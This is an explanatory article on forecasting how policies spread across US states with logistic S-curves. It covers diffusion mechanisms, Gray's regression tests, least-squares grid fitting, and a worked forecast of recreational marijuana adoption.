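# Forecasting the spread of a policy across jurisdictions with logistic S-curves

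## What does it mean for a policy to spread along an S-curve?

Policy diffusion is the spread of a policy from one government to another, where earlier governments' choices affect later ones. In the United States, lotteries, seat-belt laws, same-sex marriage and legal marijuana all began in one or a few states and then spread to others. When researchers plot the number of states with such a policy against time, the line often looks like a stretched S, nearly flat at first, then steep, then nearly flat again. A forecaster who has seen only the beginning of the S can fit a curve to it, most simply a logistic curve, and extend it to estimate how many governments will end up with the policy and when the count will pass a given number.

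A jurisdiction is a government able to adopt the policy on its own, such as a US state or a country. A jurisdiction adopts the policy by enacting it, and each adoption is dated to a year. The adoption curve plots the running total of jurisdictions that have adopted, or their share of all jurisdictions, against time. Most of the research covers the fifty US states. Connor and Clauset (2018), in *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law*, attribute this to the states' partial autonomy and the long record of their laws.

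### Why governments copy one another

*Four Ways We Can Improve Policy Diffusion Research* (Gilardi, 2016) reports that political scientists largely agree on what diffusion means: a government's decisions are "systematically conditioned by prior policy choices" made in other jurisdictions. A rising number of adoptions is not enough to show diffusion, because thirty states might each adopt a policy in response to the same new drug or the same recession, without being influenced by one another.

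Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, used antismoking rules in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000 to distinguish four reasons why one government follows another. One is learning, in which officials adopt a policy because they see that it did well elsewhere. Doing well may mean that the policy met its goals or only that its sponsors won re-election. Gilardi cites a finding that states tended to copy children's health insurance programs from states that had raised coverage while keeping costs low.

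Economic competition can speed or slow a policy's spread. A state may start a lottery because its residents are crossing the border to buy tickets, but a city may not ban smoking in restaurants because officials fear that diners will go to the next town.

Imitation is copying someone in order to resemble them. Shipan and Volden compare it to jumping off the garage roof because your older brother did, whereas learning is like keeping your hand off a hot burner after watching someone else get burned. In their data, small cities imitated bigger neighbors, though this effect was shorter-lived than the effects of the other mechanisms.

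Pressure, which they call coercion, can also spread a policy. The threat of losing federal highway money got states to lower their speed limits and raise their drinking ages.

Governments' reasons for copying each other are hard to tell apart in practice, since most of them predict that a government will act after its neighbors do. Gilardi reproduces a tally from a review of more than 100 diffusion studies, in which researchers had used geographic closeness as a measure of learning ten times, of imitation eleven times and of competition three times. A forecaster who only wants to know how many governments will adopt a policy can leave the question of motive open, up to a point. It still matters who copies whom, and that has changed. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, examined 602 state policies and found that from the 1950s to the 1990s the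 best predictor of adoption was whether nearby states had adopted. Since 2000 it has been whether states under the same party's control had adopted. More laws now reach between 11 and 20 states within ten years, but the share that gets past 20 has not grown. This is roughly what one would expect if many policies now spread quickly through one party's states and then stall.

### The shape of the curve

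At first only a few states act, and they have little experience elsewhere to go on. Mallinson and Jansa (2025), in *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*, describe the stages that follow, using terms from the general study of innovations. Early adopters, often regional leaders that other states watch, follow these innovators. An early majority deliberates longer before adopting, and public opinion tends to speed adoption at this stage. A late majority joins once holding out has become unusual. The laggards come last and may need a change of government or public mood before they adopt. State lotteries began to spread in 1964 and had reached 27 states by 1986, but the total did not reach 44 until 2013.

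The S has a companion, the count of new adoptions in each year, which in a tidy case rises and falls like a bell. Take an invented policy that spreads over nine years:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New adoptions | 1 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Running total | 1 | 3 | 8 | 17 | 29 | 38 | 43 | 45 | 46 |

The middle row is the bell curve and the bottom row is the S-curve. The height of the bell each year is how much the S rises that year, so the S is steepest in year 5, when the bell peaks. After that, the total still grows, but by less each year.

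Gray (1973), in *Innovation in the States*, drew both lines for the rule that high-school teachers must hold a degree, which 44 states adopted between 1896 and 1966. The yearly adoptions came close to a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Aid to families with dependent children, a welfare program that all 48 states of the time adopted between 1911 and 1937, instead spread in waves that gradually died down.

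Gray considered three explanations from earlier research for why adoption dates form a bell curve. The dates may depend on many small, unrelated causes, and sums of such causes tend to produce a normal distribution. Or a group of states may behave like a person learning a skill, whose progress also follows an S-curve. Or adopters may influence states that have not yet adopted, and this influence grows as more states adopt. Gray preferred the third explanation, because state officials visibly take cues from one another, and built an equation on it. But Gray noted that a bell curve can arise without such influence, so an S-shaped adoption curve is weak evidence of copying. The curve can still help forecast later adoptions, provided that whatever produced its early part continues to operate.

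Both the length and the height of the S vary enormously. These are some of the laws in Gray's collection, with the dates of the first and last adoptions then on record:

| Law | Period | States adopting |
|---|---|---|
| State boards of education | 1784–1949 | 40 |
| Compulsory school attendance | 1852–1918 | 48 |
| Old-age assistance | 1923–1938 | 48 |
| Fair employment | 1945–1966 | 28 |
| Fair housing | 1937–1965 | 19 |

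Some of the low totals belong to laws that were still spreading when Gray wrote. Others may reflect states that were never going to adopt, which Gray suggests could be because their constitutions were hard to amend or their political cultures were hostile to the idea. A more recent example is the Health Care Compact, an agreement among states that asked Congress to give them authority over health care. Mallinson and Jansa cite a 2016 count of four members, all conservative states.

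### Where the dates come from

Every adoption curve is drawn from a table of states and the years they adopted a policy. The political scientist Jack Walker compiled the collection that launched the field. According to Baumgartner (2006), in *The Diffusion of Innovations Among the American States*, Walker was running an internship program in Michigan's state capital when he noticed how often lawmakers asked agency officials whether other states offered a precedent. Walker (1969), in *The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States*, then studied 88 programs across the 48 contiguous states, leaving out Alaska and Hawaii because their dates were so often missing. The archived data, published as *Diffusion of Public Policy Innovation Among the American States* (Walker, 1984), cover 85 programs and draw on state agency publications, books and periodicals. Walker counted a program as an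 innovation if it was new to the state adopting it, however old it was elsewhere.

Boehmke and Skinner (2012), in *State Policy Innovativeness Revisited*, extended the collection to 189 policies, among them bottle deposits, lotteries and seat-belt laws. They took 43 of the additions from published diffusion studies and found the rest through the National Conference of State Legislatures, interest groups and think tanks. Their count also includes measures that voters approved at the ballot box, whereas Walker had accepted only laws passed by legislatures. They excluded the District of Columbia because it is not a state.

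They also admit that they used a convenience sample, adding whatever policies they could find dates for. Mallinson and Jansa relay the criticism that most diffusion research samples policies that many states adopted. A forecaster who learns from such a sample will probably overestimate how far the next policy will spread.

A larger successor, the State Policy Innovation and Diffusion database, combines Boehmke and Skinner's data with several other collections and covers more than 700 policies. In the version distributed as *policies* with the statistics package NetworkInference, adoption dates run from 1691 to 2017, and each policy has between 1 and 50 adopters, with an average of 24. DellaVigna and Kim, who took most of their 602 policies from the database, report that each entry gives a one-line description, a source, a policy area and the year in which each state adopted the policy, if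 it did. The database treats adoption as yes or no, so any state with a minimum wage counts as having adopted one, whatever the level.

The compiler must also decide when two differently worded laws are the same policy. Sometimes this is easy. In the 1930s states rushed to pass "fair trade" laws, which let manufacturers fix the retail price of their goods, and Shepard (1978), in *The Economic Effects of Repealing Fair Trade Laws*, notes that several misprints in California's original law reappeared in most states' laws. Walker mentions that seventeen states copied an Arkansas version, word for word or nearly so, and that Arkansas had taken the text from a druggists' trade association. At the other extreme, state laws on charter schools, early voting and hate crimes differ a good deal in substance. A compiler who defines the policy broadly will get an earlier first adoption and a higher total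 than one who defines it narrowly, and the curves fitted to their tables may not resemble each other.

Adoption data mostly leaves out repeals, so the curve can never fall. Mississippi, South Carolina and Virginia remain among the 48 adopters of compulsory school attendance, although Gray notes that all three revoked it at some point. The larger database also omits repeals, because its compilers considered them rare. Connor and Clauset dropped alcohol prohibition from their data because states had reversed their laws while it was still spreading.

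### What a forecaster can ask

Suppose ten of the fifty states have adopted a policy in the six years since the first one did. A forecaster might estimate how many states will eventually adopt it, which is the ceiling where the curve flattens out, or how fast adoption will reach that level, which depends on the growth rate. The forecaster could also estimate when the count will pass a threshold, say 25 states. A manufacturer that sells nationwide might redesign its product once half the states regulate it, and would care far more about that date than about the final total.

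The date a policy reaches 25 states depends on how fast it spreads and how many states eventually adopt it. A policy that spreads quickly but levels off at 20 states will never reach 25, so a forecaster who assumes that every state will eventually adopt it can predict a precise date for something that won't happen. A policy that spreads slowly but has a high ceiling may well reach 25, though decades later.

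### National action

State-by-state spread can also end abruptly through national action, meaning a federal statute, court ruling or executive order that applies a state-level policy to the whole country. Massachusetts became the first state to allow same-sex marriage in 2004, and eleven years later the Supreme Court extended it to every state in *Obergefell v. Hodges*. When this happens, the adoption curve jumps to fifty. Connor and Clauset treat statutes, rulings and executive orders as equivalent. Their other examples are Katie's Law, a statute that funds DNA collection from people arrested for felonies, and the executive order program that lets immigrants brought to the country as children stay for renewable two-year periods. They define a policy's threshold as the number of states that had adopted it just before the jump, which varies widely among policies.

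State adoptions do not necessarily bring national action closer. Gilardi describes two rival ideas, which Shipan and Volden developed for cities and their state governments. Local laws may accumulate until the higher government steps in to harmonize them (a snowball), or they may satisfy the demand and reduce the pressure on it to act (a valve). For antismoking laws, the valve effect appeared where state legislatures had few resources, and the snowball effect where they were more professional. Gilardi also reports that members of Congress are more likely to sponsor a bill to make a policy national if their own state has it, but that this effect fades as the bill advances.

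Federal funding differs from national action because the states still choose whether to adopt the policy. According to DellaVigna and Kim, when the federal government began paying part of the cost of Medicaid, the health insurance program for people on low incomes, in January 1966, 26 states enacted it within a year, 37 within two, and nearly all within four. These are real adoptions, but their curve has hardly any slow start.

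National action also makes it impossible to observe how many states would have adopted a policy on their own, or when the last of them would have done so. For same-sex marriage, the upper part of the S is therefore missing, and the final count of fifty is not evidence of where the states would have stopped.

### From description to forecast

For most of the S-curve's history, researchers used it to describe policies that had already spread. From 1990 the field's main tool was event history analysis, a statistical method that estimates the chance that a given state will adopt a policy in a given year from factors such as its finances, its politics and what its neighbors have done. Researchers used this method to explain past adoptions, usually of one policy at a time. In 2018 Connor and Clauset still called the research "largely retrospective and descriptive", and in 2025 Mallinson and Jansa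 wrote that such analyses are necessarily retrospective.

Mallinson and Jansa also show that an explanation of why a policy spreads can be unreliable while the policy is still spreading. An early study by Mallinson and a co-author found that medical marijuana laws spread between states with similar ideologies, but that pattern disappeared when the two repeated the work with more years of adoptions.

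The literature on forecasting from the curve itself is recent and small. Its central work, Connor and Clauset's study, uses only the dates of the first five or ten adoptions and treats all states as interchangeable.

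## What does the logistic equation say about how a policy spreads?

The curve that Connor and Clauset extend from the first few adoptions is the solution of a short equation that comes from the study of population growth. Let P be the share of states that have adopted a policy, and t the number of years since the first one did. Then

dP/dt = rP(1 − P/K)

The left side is the pace of adoption at a given moment, measured as the share of states that join per year. On the right, r is the growth rate per year and K is the ceiling, written as a share of the states. The factor P makes the pace rise with the share of states that have already adopted. The factor 1 − P/K is the fraction of the ceiling not yet reached, and it falls from nearly one to zero as P rises to K.

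While adopters are few, 1 − P/K is close to one and growth is almost exponential, with each year adding about r times the total so far. Near the ceiling, P hardly changes, and the gap between P and K shrinks by a roughly constant proportion each year. The curve is steepest at its midpoint because the product of P and 1 − P/K is largest when P is half of K.

To get from the equation to the curve, put everything that involves P on one side:

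dP / [P(1 − P/K)] = r dt

The fraction on the left splits into 1/P + 1/(K − P), and integrating both sides gives

ln[P/(K − P)] = ln[P0/(K − P0)] + rt

where P0 is the starting share, the value of P at time zero. Solving for P gives the form Connor and Clauset use:

P(t) = K·P0·e^(rt) / (K + P0·(e^(rt) − 1))

K, the share of states that eventually adopt the policy, is set to 50/50, or 1. P0, the share that has adopted it at the start, is usually about 1/50 because most policies begin in a single state. Differences between policies' curves therefore come mostly from r, the growth rate.

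When K is 1, the left side of the derivation's middle line is the log-odds of adoption, the logarithm of the ratio of adopters to non-adopters. On a logistic curve the log-odds rise by r every year, so plotting them against time gives a straight line with slope r. Departures from logistic growth are much easier to see on this plot, where they bend the line, than on the original S-curve.

The same curve also has a form built around the midpoint tm, the moment when P reaches half of K:

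P(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − tm))), with tm = ln[(K − P0)/P0] / r

*Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (Vitanov and Ausloos, 2012) uses a version of this form with three numbers to estimate: the ceiling, the growth rate and a constant that fixes the midpoint.

### Fifty states at a growth rate of 0.30

Suppose there are fifty states, with K = 1 and r = 0.30. The share of states still to adopt is then 1 − P, and the equation gives each of them a yearly chance of adopting of about rP. (The chance is approximate because rP is the rate at one instant, and P changes during the year.) With five adopters, each of the other 45 states has a 3% chance of adopting in the coming year. With 25 adopters the chance is 15%, and it can never exceed 30%.

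| Years since first adoption | 0 | 5 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that have adopted | 1 | 4.2 | 14.5 | 25.1 | 32.4 | 44.6 | 48.7 |
| Yearly chance for each remaining state | 0.6% | 2.5% | 8.7% | 15.1% | 19.4% | 26.8% | 29.2% |
| Pace, in states per year | 0.29 | 1.15 | 3.09 | 3.75 | 3.42 | 1.45 | 0.39 |

The pace of adoption peaks at rK/4, or 3.75 states a year, about thirteen years in. After that, each remaining state keeps becoming more likely to adopt the policy, but the pace falls because fewer states are left. The rise from 10% to 90% of the states takes ln 81 / r years, or 14.6 years, because the odds increase 81-fold, from 1/9 to 9, and the log-odds rise by r a year.

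Changing r stretches or compresses the curve in time. Halving r to 0.15 doubles the time it takes to reach any given share, so the midpoint comes after 26 years instead of 13. Changing P0 shifts the whole curve earlier or later. Lowering the starting share from 0.02 to 0.01 delays the midpoint by a little over two years.

The equation also allows fractions of a state to adopt and leaves out chance. Connor and Clauset judge that the fractions reduce accuracy only slightly. Chance matters more, at least early on. In the first row of numbers above, one state has adopted and the pace is 0.29 states a year, so the second adoption should come after 3.4 years on average. But if each of the other 49 states independently has a 0.6% yearly chance of adopting, the second adoption will come within a year about a quarter of the time, and will take more than five years nearly as often. Five early adopters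 are a small population, and for small populations with significant random fluctuations, Vitanov and Ausloos recommend models that include chance. They recommend equations without chance only where those fluctuations are insignificant.

### What the equation takes for granted

K, the share of states open to the policy, stays constant from the first year to the last. The equation therefore can't describe a policy whose firmest opponents come to accept it halfway through, or one whose remaining potential adopters reject it after a scandal. Even the number of states has changed over time. Connor and Clauset treat all fifty as having existed throughout, although 21 of their 170 policies began spreading before 1892, when the Union had at most 44 states. Vitanov and Ausloos describe variants in which the pool of possible adopters grows over time.

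The growth rate is constant too, so a given number of adopters has the same effect on the remaining states in the thirtieth year as in the third. The equation therefore cannot represent a law that barely spreads for a decade and then passes in most states soon after a notorious crime. The curve is also symmetric, so adoption must slow down after the midpoint in the same way that it sped up before it. In the equation, states respond immediately to the current number of adopters, whereas real legislatures need time to hear about a law, draft a bill and pass it.

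The logistic equation uses only the total number of adopters, so California's adoption counts as much as Wyoming's, and a distant state's as much as a neighbor's. Every state that has not yet adopted has the same chance of going next. This rules out regional clusters and policies that spread through one party's states and stop there, though DellaVigna and Kim found that the best predictors of adoption were geography and, later, party control. If states were interchangeable, the order in which they adopted one law would not help predict the order for the next. Gray tested this for twelve laws by ranking the states on each and correlating the ranks. The average correlation was 0.67 among civil rights laws, 0.41 among welfare laws and 0.17 among education laws. Adoption can still follow the curve when the order is predictable, because the curve tracks only the number of adopters, but the late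 pace then depends on which states are left.

In the logistic equation, all the pressure to adopt comes from earlier adopters. With no adopters the pace is zero, so the equation cannot account for the first adoption, and the forecaster has to supply it. The equation also excludes anything that reaches all the states at once, such as a federal grant or a national scare. If such an outside push were the only force, the pace would be a(K − P), where a is the strength of the push. Adoption would be fastest at the start and slow down from there, so the curve would not be S-shaped.

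Boushey (2012), in *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory and the Diffusion of Innovations*, describes a mixed model that combines influence from outside the states with influence between them. It reduces to the logistic equation when the outside influence is zero. Boushey estimated the outside influence on 81 policies. It was zero for the Amber Alert, the public alarm for abducted children, and highest for motorcycle-helmet laws, which federal highway money encouraged. *Modeling the diffusion of public policy innovations among the U.S. States* (Mahajan, Haynes and Bal Kumar, 1977) was an early application of a mathematical diffusion model to state policy. Boushey names it as the exception in a discipline that otherwise largely overlooked the mixed model.

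The logistic equation also assumes that states never repeal a policy once they adopt it. The pace of adoption is positive whenever P is between zero and K, so the curve cannot fall and cannot describe a policy that many states try and then abandon. Occasional repeals are less of a problem. Vitanov and Ausloos give a model with an extra term for adopters who drop out at a steady rate. With such a term in the fifty-state example, where 3% of adopters repeal the law each year and are free to adopt it again, the number of states with the law still follows a logistic curve, with a growth rate of 0.27 and a ceiling of 45 states.

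### Gray's test on twelve laws

Gray worked with nearly the same equation in 1973, in yearly steps. If A is the share of states that have adopted by a given year, the increase over the next year is

b·A·(L − A)

L is the same as K, the largest share of states that could ever adopt the law, and b times L corresponds roughly to r. Gray derived the product in the equation by pairing every state that has adopted the law with every state that hasn't. The model assumes that leaders from each pair meet, and b is the probability that a meeting leads to another adoption. Gray recognized that this assumed complete mixing, no outside source and no repeal, and suggested that later models relax the first two assumptions. Unlike Connor and Clauset, Gray estimated L from the data, to allow for states that would never adopt.

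The twelve laws concerned education, welfare and civil rights. Gray picked laws that had spread slowly and, as far as possible, without federal involvement. For each law, Gray used regression to predict a year's share of adopters from the previous year's share and its square. The squared term represents the interaction between adopters and non-adopters, so Gray then reran the regression without it to see how much it contributed. R² is the proportion of the variation that the regression accounts for, with 1 as a perfect fit.

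| Law | Years from first to last adoption on record | R² with interaction | R² without | Interaction significant? | Estimated ceiling | Share that had adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State boards of education | 165 | 0.9951 | 0.9950 | Yes | 0.791 | 0.840 |
| Chief state school officer | 77 | 0.9962 | 0.9958 | Yes | 0.731 | 0.777 |
| Degree for high-school teachers | 70 | 0.9976 | 0.9967 | Yes | 0.895 | 0.924 |
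| Compulsory school attendance | 66 | 0.9960 | 0.9958 | No | 1.019 | 1.000 |
| Merit system for welfare staff | 59 | 0.9453 | 0.9415 | Yes | 1.486 | 1.000 |
| Aid to the blind | 47 | 0.9931 | 0.9918 | Yes | 1.145 | 1.000 |
| Degree for elementary teachers | 39 | 0.9931 | 0.9928 | No | 1.014 | 0.966 |
| Fair housing | 28 | 0.9841 | 0.9831 | No | 0.391 | 0.399 |
| Aid to families with dependent children | 26 | 0.9380 | 0.9376 | No | 0.769 | 1.000 |
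| Fair employment | 21 | 0.9615 | 0.9614 | No | 0.468 | 0.588 |
| Public accommodations | 19 | 0.9756 | 0.9750 | No | 0.590 | 0.651 |
| Old-age assistance | 15 | 0.9772 | 0.9696 | Yes | 1.079 | 1.000 |

The equation appears to fit very well, with an R² of at least 0.938 for every law. The lowest value is for aid to families with dependent children, which clearly did not spread the way the equation requires. Eighteen states adopted it in 1913, only the second year of its spread. Gray attributed these adoptions to the Progressive movement, whose party had averaged 15.2% of the vote in the previous governor's race in those states, compared with 6.5% in the states that adopted later.

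The estimated ceilings are less impressive. Gray considered eight of the twelve close to the observed share, which is fair as a rough description, but none of the twelve is literally possible. Seven are lower than the share of states that had already adopted, and the other five are above 100%. This is partly because the regression includes a constant term, which the logistic equation does not have. These estimates also came from nearly complete curves, while a forecaster has only the beginning of one.

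The interaction term was statistically significant for six of the twelve laws: three of the five on education, three of the four on welfare and none of the three on civil rights. Gray attributed the civil rights result to resistance from particularly immune states. Even where the term was significant, it added only 0.0001 to 0.0076 to R². The simpler regression, which omits the term, lacks the logistic equation's central idea. When its coefficient on last year's share is below one, it is the outside-push model in yearly steps.

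Both regressions fit so well because they predict a running total from the previous year's running total, and the two are never far apart. If 48 states adopted a law at exactly one a year, the running total would be a straight line, not an S-curve. A forecast each year that no more states will adopt would always be wrong, but its R² would be 0.995, higher than eight of Gray's twelve. At three states a year, the same forecast would get 0.946. A high R² on cumulative data therefore partly measures how long the policy took to spread. Gray noticed that education laws fitted best and mentioned their longer histories as a possible reason. Their R² in the table above averages 0.996, against 0.974 for the civil rights laws and 0.963 for the welfare laws.

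Predicting the new adoptions in each year, or the later part of a curve from the earlier part, would be a stronger test of the equation. Gray did neither, but recognized that a good fit does not settle the matter, noting that other S-shaped curves fit this kind of data equally well and citing the mathematician William Feller's warning against treating curve fitting as a test of theory. The significance tests also rely on assumptions about the errors, and Gray's two checks on the errors gave conflicting results.

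### Copying and its look-alikes

Eyestone (1977), in *Confusion, Diffusion, and Innovation*, re-examined Gray's data and noticed that the interaction term tended to matter for the laws that spread slowly. In the table above, it is significant for five of the six laws that took more than forty years, but only one of the six that took less. If adopters were prompting other states to adopt, we would expect the term to matter more for the laws that spread quickly. Eyestone inferred that policies must also spread in other ways, some directly from a federal model and others through emulation within separate groups of states.

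The pattern could simply reflect the length of each record. A longer record contains more yearly observations, so a smaller effect can be statistically significant. The interaction term was significant for state boards of education, where it added 0.0001 to R² over 165 years, but not for fair housing, where it added about ten times as much over 28 years. Under either explanation, the test is a poor way to detect influence.

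Eyestone uses the minimum wage as an example of federal influence. A first wave of state laws was followed by a period when courts struck them down. A federal statute in 1938 set off a second wave, and states that already had laws then amended them to follow the federal one. No single logistic curve could describe that history, because it includes both a reversal and federal influence.

More broadly, a significant interaction term does not prove that states influence one another. Wikisum's *Eyestone*, a summary by graduate students that its host does not vouch for, attributes to Eyestone the point that interaction and influence can each occur without the other. The fifty-state example shows how interaction can appear without influence. In that example, each remaining state's yearly chance of adopting rises from 0.6% to 29.2% over 25 years because more and more states have adopted. Now suppose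 that no state pays any attention to the others, but that shifting national opinion raises the chances by exactly the same amount each year. The expected number of adopters in every year is the same, and so is the fitted curve, so Gray's regression would show the same interaction in both cases.

Looking at individual states instead of totals does not automatically solve this. *Policy Emulation or Policy Convergence?* (2009) examines a method that compares states in pairs to see whether one moves toward another's policy. It finds that the usual version greatly overstates copying, because later adopters will seem to follow the early ones even when they act independently. The result in Young's *Innovation diffusion in heterogeneous populations* (2007) is more hopeful. Contagion, social influence and social learning each restrict how an adoption curve can accelerate, even when the potential adopters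 differ from one another. In principle, a researcher can therefore tell these three processes apart from the curve, but fifty states with adoption dates recorded only to the year may not provide enough detail.

While conditions hold steady, a forecaster who needs only the shape of the curve doesn't need to know whether copying or drifting opinion drives adoption, because both lead to the same curve and the same crossing date. The difference matters once something disturbs the process. Suppose that in year ten of the example, with 14.5 states on board, five more adopt at once for reasons of their own. If states copy one another, the yearly chance that each remaining state adopts jumps from 8.7% to 11.7%, and the forecaster should revise the forecast to move its remaining dates earlier. If opinion is the cause, the chance stays at 8.7% and the burst only reduces the number of states left to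 act. Or suppose that opinion stops shifting in year ten. Under copying, the spread carries on as before, but if opinion was driving it, adoption slows from about three states a year instead of speeding up to nearly four.

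## How is the curve fitted to the first adoptions and turned into a date?

Fitting the logistic curve means choosing a growth rate r and a starting share P0 that bring the curve as close as possible to the shares of states observed so far. Connor and Clauset do this by grid search, which means trying every pair of values on a fixed list and keeping the best. For one policy and one threshold, the steps are these:

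1. List the year in which each state adopted the policy. Call the year of the first adoption year 0, and divide each year's running total by 50 to get the observed share, y(t).
2. Set the ceiling K to 1, so that the curve levels off at fifty states.
3. Write down a list of candidate values for r and another for P0, all of them positive.
4. For each pair of candidates, calculate the curve's share P(t) in every observed year after year 0, and add up the squared gaps: SS = Σ (y(t) − P(t))².
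5. Keep the pair with the smallest total.
6. Extend that pair's curve into the future and find when it reaches the threshold.

The total in step 4 is the sum of squared errors. Squaring keeps gaps above and below the curve from canceling out and gives large gaps extra weight. Missing by four states in one year adds as much to the total as missing by one state in each of sixteen years.

P0 is usually about 1/50, but Connor and Clauset let it vary slightly because this often improves the fit. The curve rises smoothly, but adoptions are counted in whole states, so a policy with one adopter has a recorded share of 0.02 whether its second adopter is a month or a decade away. A P0 slightly above or below 1/50 allows for this. Some policies also start in two or more states in the same year, which puts their initial share above 1/50.

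### Choosing the grid

A workable grid might have 100 values of r, from 0.01 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01, and 20 values of P0, from 0.005 to 0.100 in steps of 0.005. A computer can try all 2,000 pairs in well under a second.

The usual alternative to a grid search is to start from a guess and keep moving in whichever direction reduces the error. This takes fewer trials, but it can end at a local minimum, a pair of values that fits better than its neighbors but isn't the best overall. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways around this problem for the Bass model, the marketing version of the mixed model of outside and internal influence. Genetic algorithms generate new candidates from the better old ones, and simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape a local minimum. There is little need for either with only two parameters.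 A grid search becomes less practical as parameters are added, since each one multiplies the number of trials. Fifty candidate ceilings would raise the 2,000 trials to 100,000, and six parameters with 100 values each would require a trillion.

A grid can also be too coarse. If the best r is 0.25 but the list goes up in steps of 0.1, the search can only return 0.2 or 0.3. With P0 at 0.04, the curve then reaches 25 states after 15.9 or 10.6 years instead of 12.7. If the list is too narrow to include the best r, the search returns the value at the nearer end, however bad the fit. When the result is at either end of the list, the forecaster should therefore extend the list and search again. Once the result lies inside the grid, a second search around it with smaller steps can add any extra precision needed.

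### The crossing date

With K equal to 1, the log-odds of adoption rise by r each year:

ln[P/(1 − P)] = ln[P0/(1 − P0)] + rt

Let θ be the threshold, written as a share of the states. At the crossing date P equals θ, so

rt = ln[θ/(1 − θ)] − ln[P0/(1 − P0)]

and dividing by r gives

t = (1/r)·ln[θ(1 − P0) / (P0(1 − θ))]

The logarithm is the change in log-odds required to reach the target, and r is the change per year. The waiting time is inversely proportional to r, so an r that is 10% too high makes the wait about 9% too short. Adding the same number of states takes longer near the ends of the curve than in the middle. At r = 0.30, going from 25 states to 30 takes 1.4 years, while going from 43 to 48 takes 4.5 years.

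The choice of θ is a separate problem. With the ceiling fixed at fifty states, the formula gives a date for any θ below 1. Only a fit with a lower ceiling could show a policy stalling before it reaches θ.

### Recreational marijuana up to July 2018

Connor and Clauset forecast the spread of recreational marijuana laws from the nine states that had them by July 2018. Ballotpedia's *History of marijuana ballot measures and laws* lists the year and method of adoption for each state, and the National Conference of State Legislatures' *Cannabis Overview* matches it.

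| Year | t | States adopting | Running total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 0 | Colorado, Washington | 2 | 0.04 |
| 2013 | 1 | none | 2 | 0.04 |
| 2014 | 2 | Alaska, Oregon | 4 | 0.08 |
| 2015 | 3 | none | 4 | 0.08 |
| 2016 | 4 | California, Maine, Massachusetts, Nevada | 8 | 0.16 |
| 2017 | 5 | none | 8 | 0.16 |
| 2018 (to July) | 6 | Vermont | 9 | 0.18 |

The District of Columbia also legalized cannabis in 2014, but Connor and Clauset leave it out of all their analyses. Vermont counts even though its law allowed possession but not sales, according to *Data on a Specific Date*, a US government database of cannabis policies.

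Two states adopted in the first year, so a simple version of the fit holds P0 at 0.04 and varies only r. For 2016, with r = 0.30, the curve gives

P(4) = 0.04·e^1.2 / (1 + 0.04·(e^1.2 − 1)) = 0.1215

The observed share was 0.16, so the gap is 0.0385 and its square is 0.00148. The same calculation for the other years and for two neighboring values of r gives these gaps, observed minus fitted:

| Year | Observed share | r = 0.28 | r = 0.30 | r = 0.32 |
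|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.04 | −0.012 | −0.013 | −0.014 |
| 2014 | 0.08 | +0.012 | +0.009 | +0.007 |
| 2015 | 0.08 | −0.008 | −0.013 | −0.018 |
| 2016 | 0.16 | +0.047 | +0.038 | +0.030 |
| 2017 | 0.16 | +0.015 | +0.003 | −0.011 |
| 2018 | 0.18 | −0.003 | −0.021 | −0.041 |
| **Sum of squared errors** | | 0.00279 | 0.00237 | 0.00329 |

The smallest sum is at 0.30, and a finer search gives a minimum at about 0.297. The fit is only decent, with the curve almost two states too low in 2016 and one state too high in 2018.

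For 25 states, θ is 0.5 and the crossing time is ln(24)/0.30, or 10.6 years, which puts the 25th state in about mid-2022. For 30 states, the crossing time is ln(36)/0.30, or 11.9 years, which puts the 30th state in late 2023. In 2026, when t is 14, the curve is at about 37 states.

These dates treat year 0 as the start of 2012. Colorado and Washington voted that November, and 10.6 years from then is mid-2023. Data recorded only by year can't show which starting point is right, so the month in such a forecast means little.

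Other reasonable choices move the date too. Each row below changes one thing and repeats the search, with r in steps of 0.01:

| Version of the fit | Best r | 25th state |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.30 | mid-2022 |
| P0 chosen by the grid (0.045) | 0.27 | spring 2023 |
| P0 held at 1/50 | 0.43 | early 2021 |
| Laws dated by when they took effect | 0.28 | spring 2023 |
| Michigan's vote of November 2018 included | 0.31 | spring 2022 |

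Including P0 in the grid search reduces the sum of squared errors by only 5%, but it moves the forecast date for the 25th state almost nine months later. A curve with a slightly higher start and slower growth fits six years of data about as well as one with a lower start and faster growth, but the two curves diverge later. Holding P0 at 1/50 is a poor choice here because it makes the sum of squared errors about two and a half times as large.

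The row for effective dates uses *Marijuana laws* (2026), a table from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). These dates move Alaska's law to 2015 and those of Maine and Nevada to 2017, so the running totals become 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 9. The laws are the same, but the curve fits this smoother series with less than a quarter of the squared error. The eight states that legalized before 2018 all did so by ballot initiative in November of an even year, so every yearly total before 2018 includes that year's autumn election. The July 2018 total does not, and therefore omits Michigan.

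A forecast from only the first five states depends on how it treats a tie, because California, Maine, Massachusetts and Nevada all voted on the same day in 2016. If the series stops at five states, the 2016 share is 0.10, the best-fitting r is about 0.25 and the forecast date for the 25th state is 2024. If the series includes all four tied states, r is about 0.35 and the forecast date is early 2021.

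### Weaknesses of least squares on running totals

Least squares treats each year's error as independent, but errors in a running total are not, because each total includes all the earlier adoptions. Only four of the seven points in the series add new adoptions. Maine's voters approved legalization by 50.26% to 49.74%, and that one result counts three times in the fit, in the shares for 2016, 2017 and 2018. If the measure had narrowly failed, all three shares would have been 0.02 lower, r would have dropped to 0.27, and the projected date for the 25th state would have moved to late 2023.

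Fitting a curve to running totals makes the fit look more certain than it is. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, measured this effect on simulated epidemics. They generated 500 outbreaks at each of three levels of measurement noise, using a model that included chance, and then fitted a version without chance to both the weekly new cases and the running totals. Their estimates of how contagious the disease was were about right on average with either kind of data. But with running totals, the 99% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 25% of the time. They advise modelers never to fit running totals when the raw counts are available.

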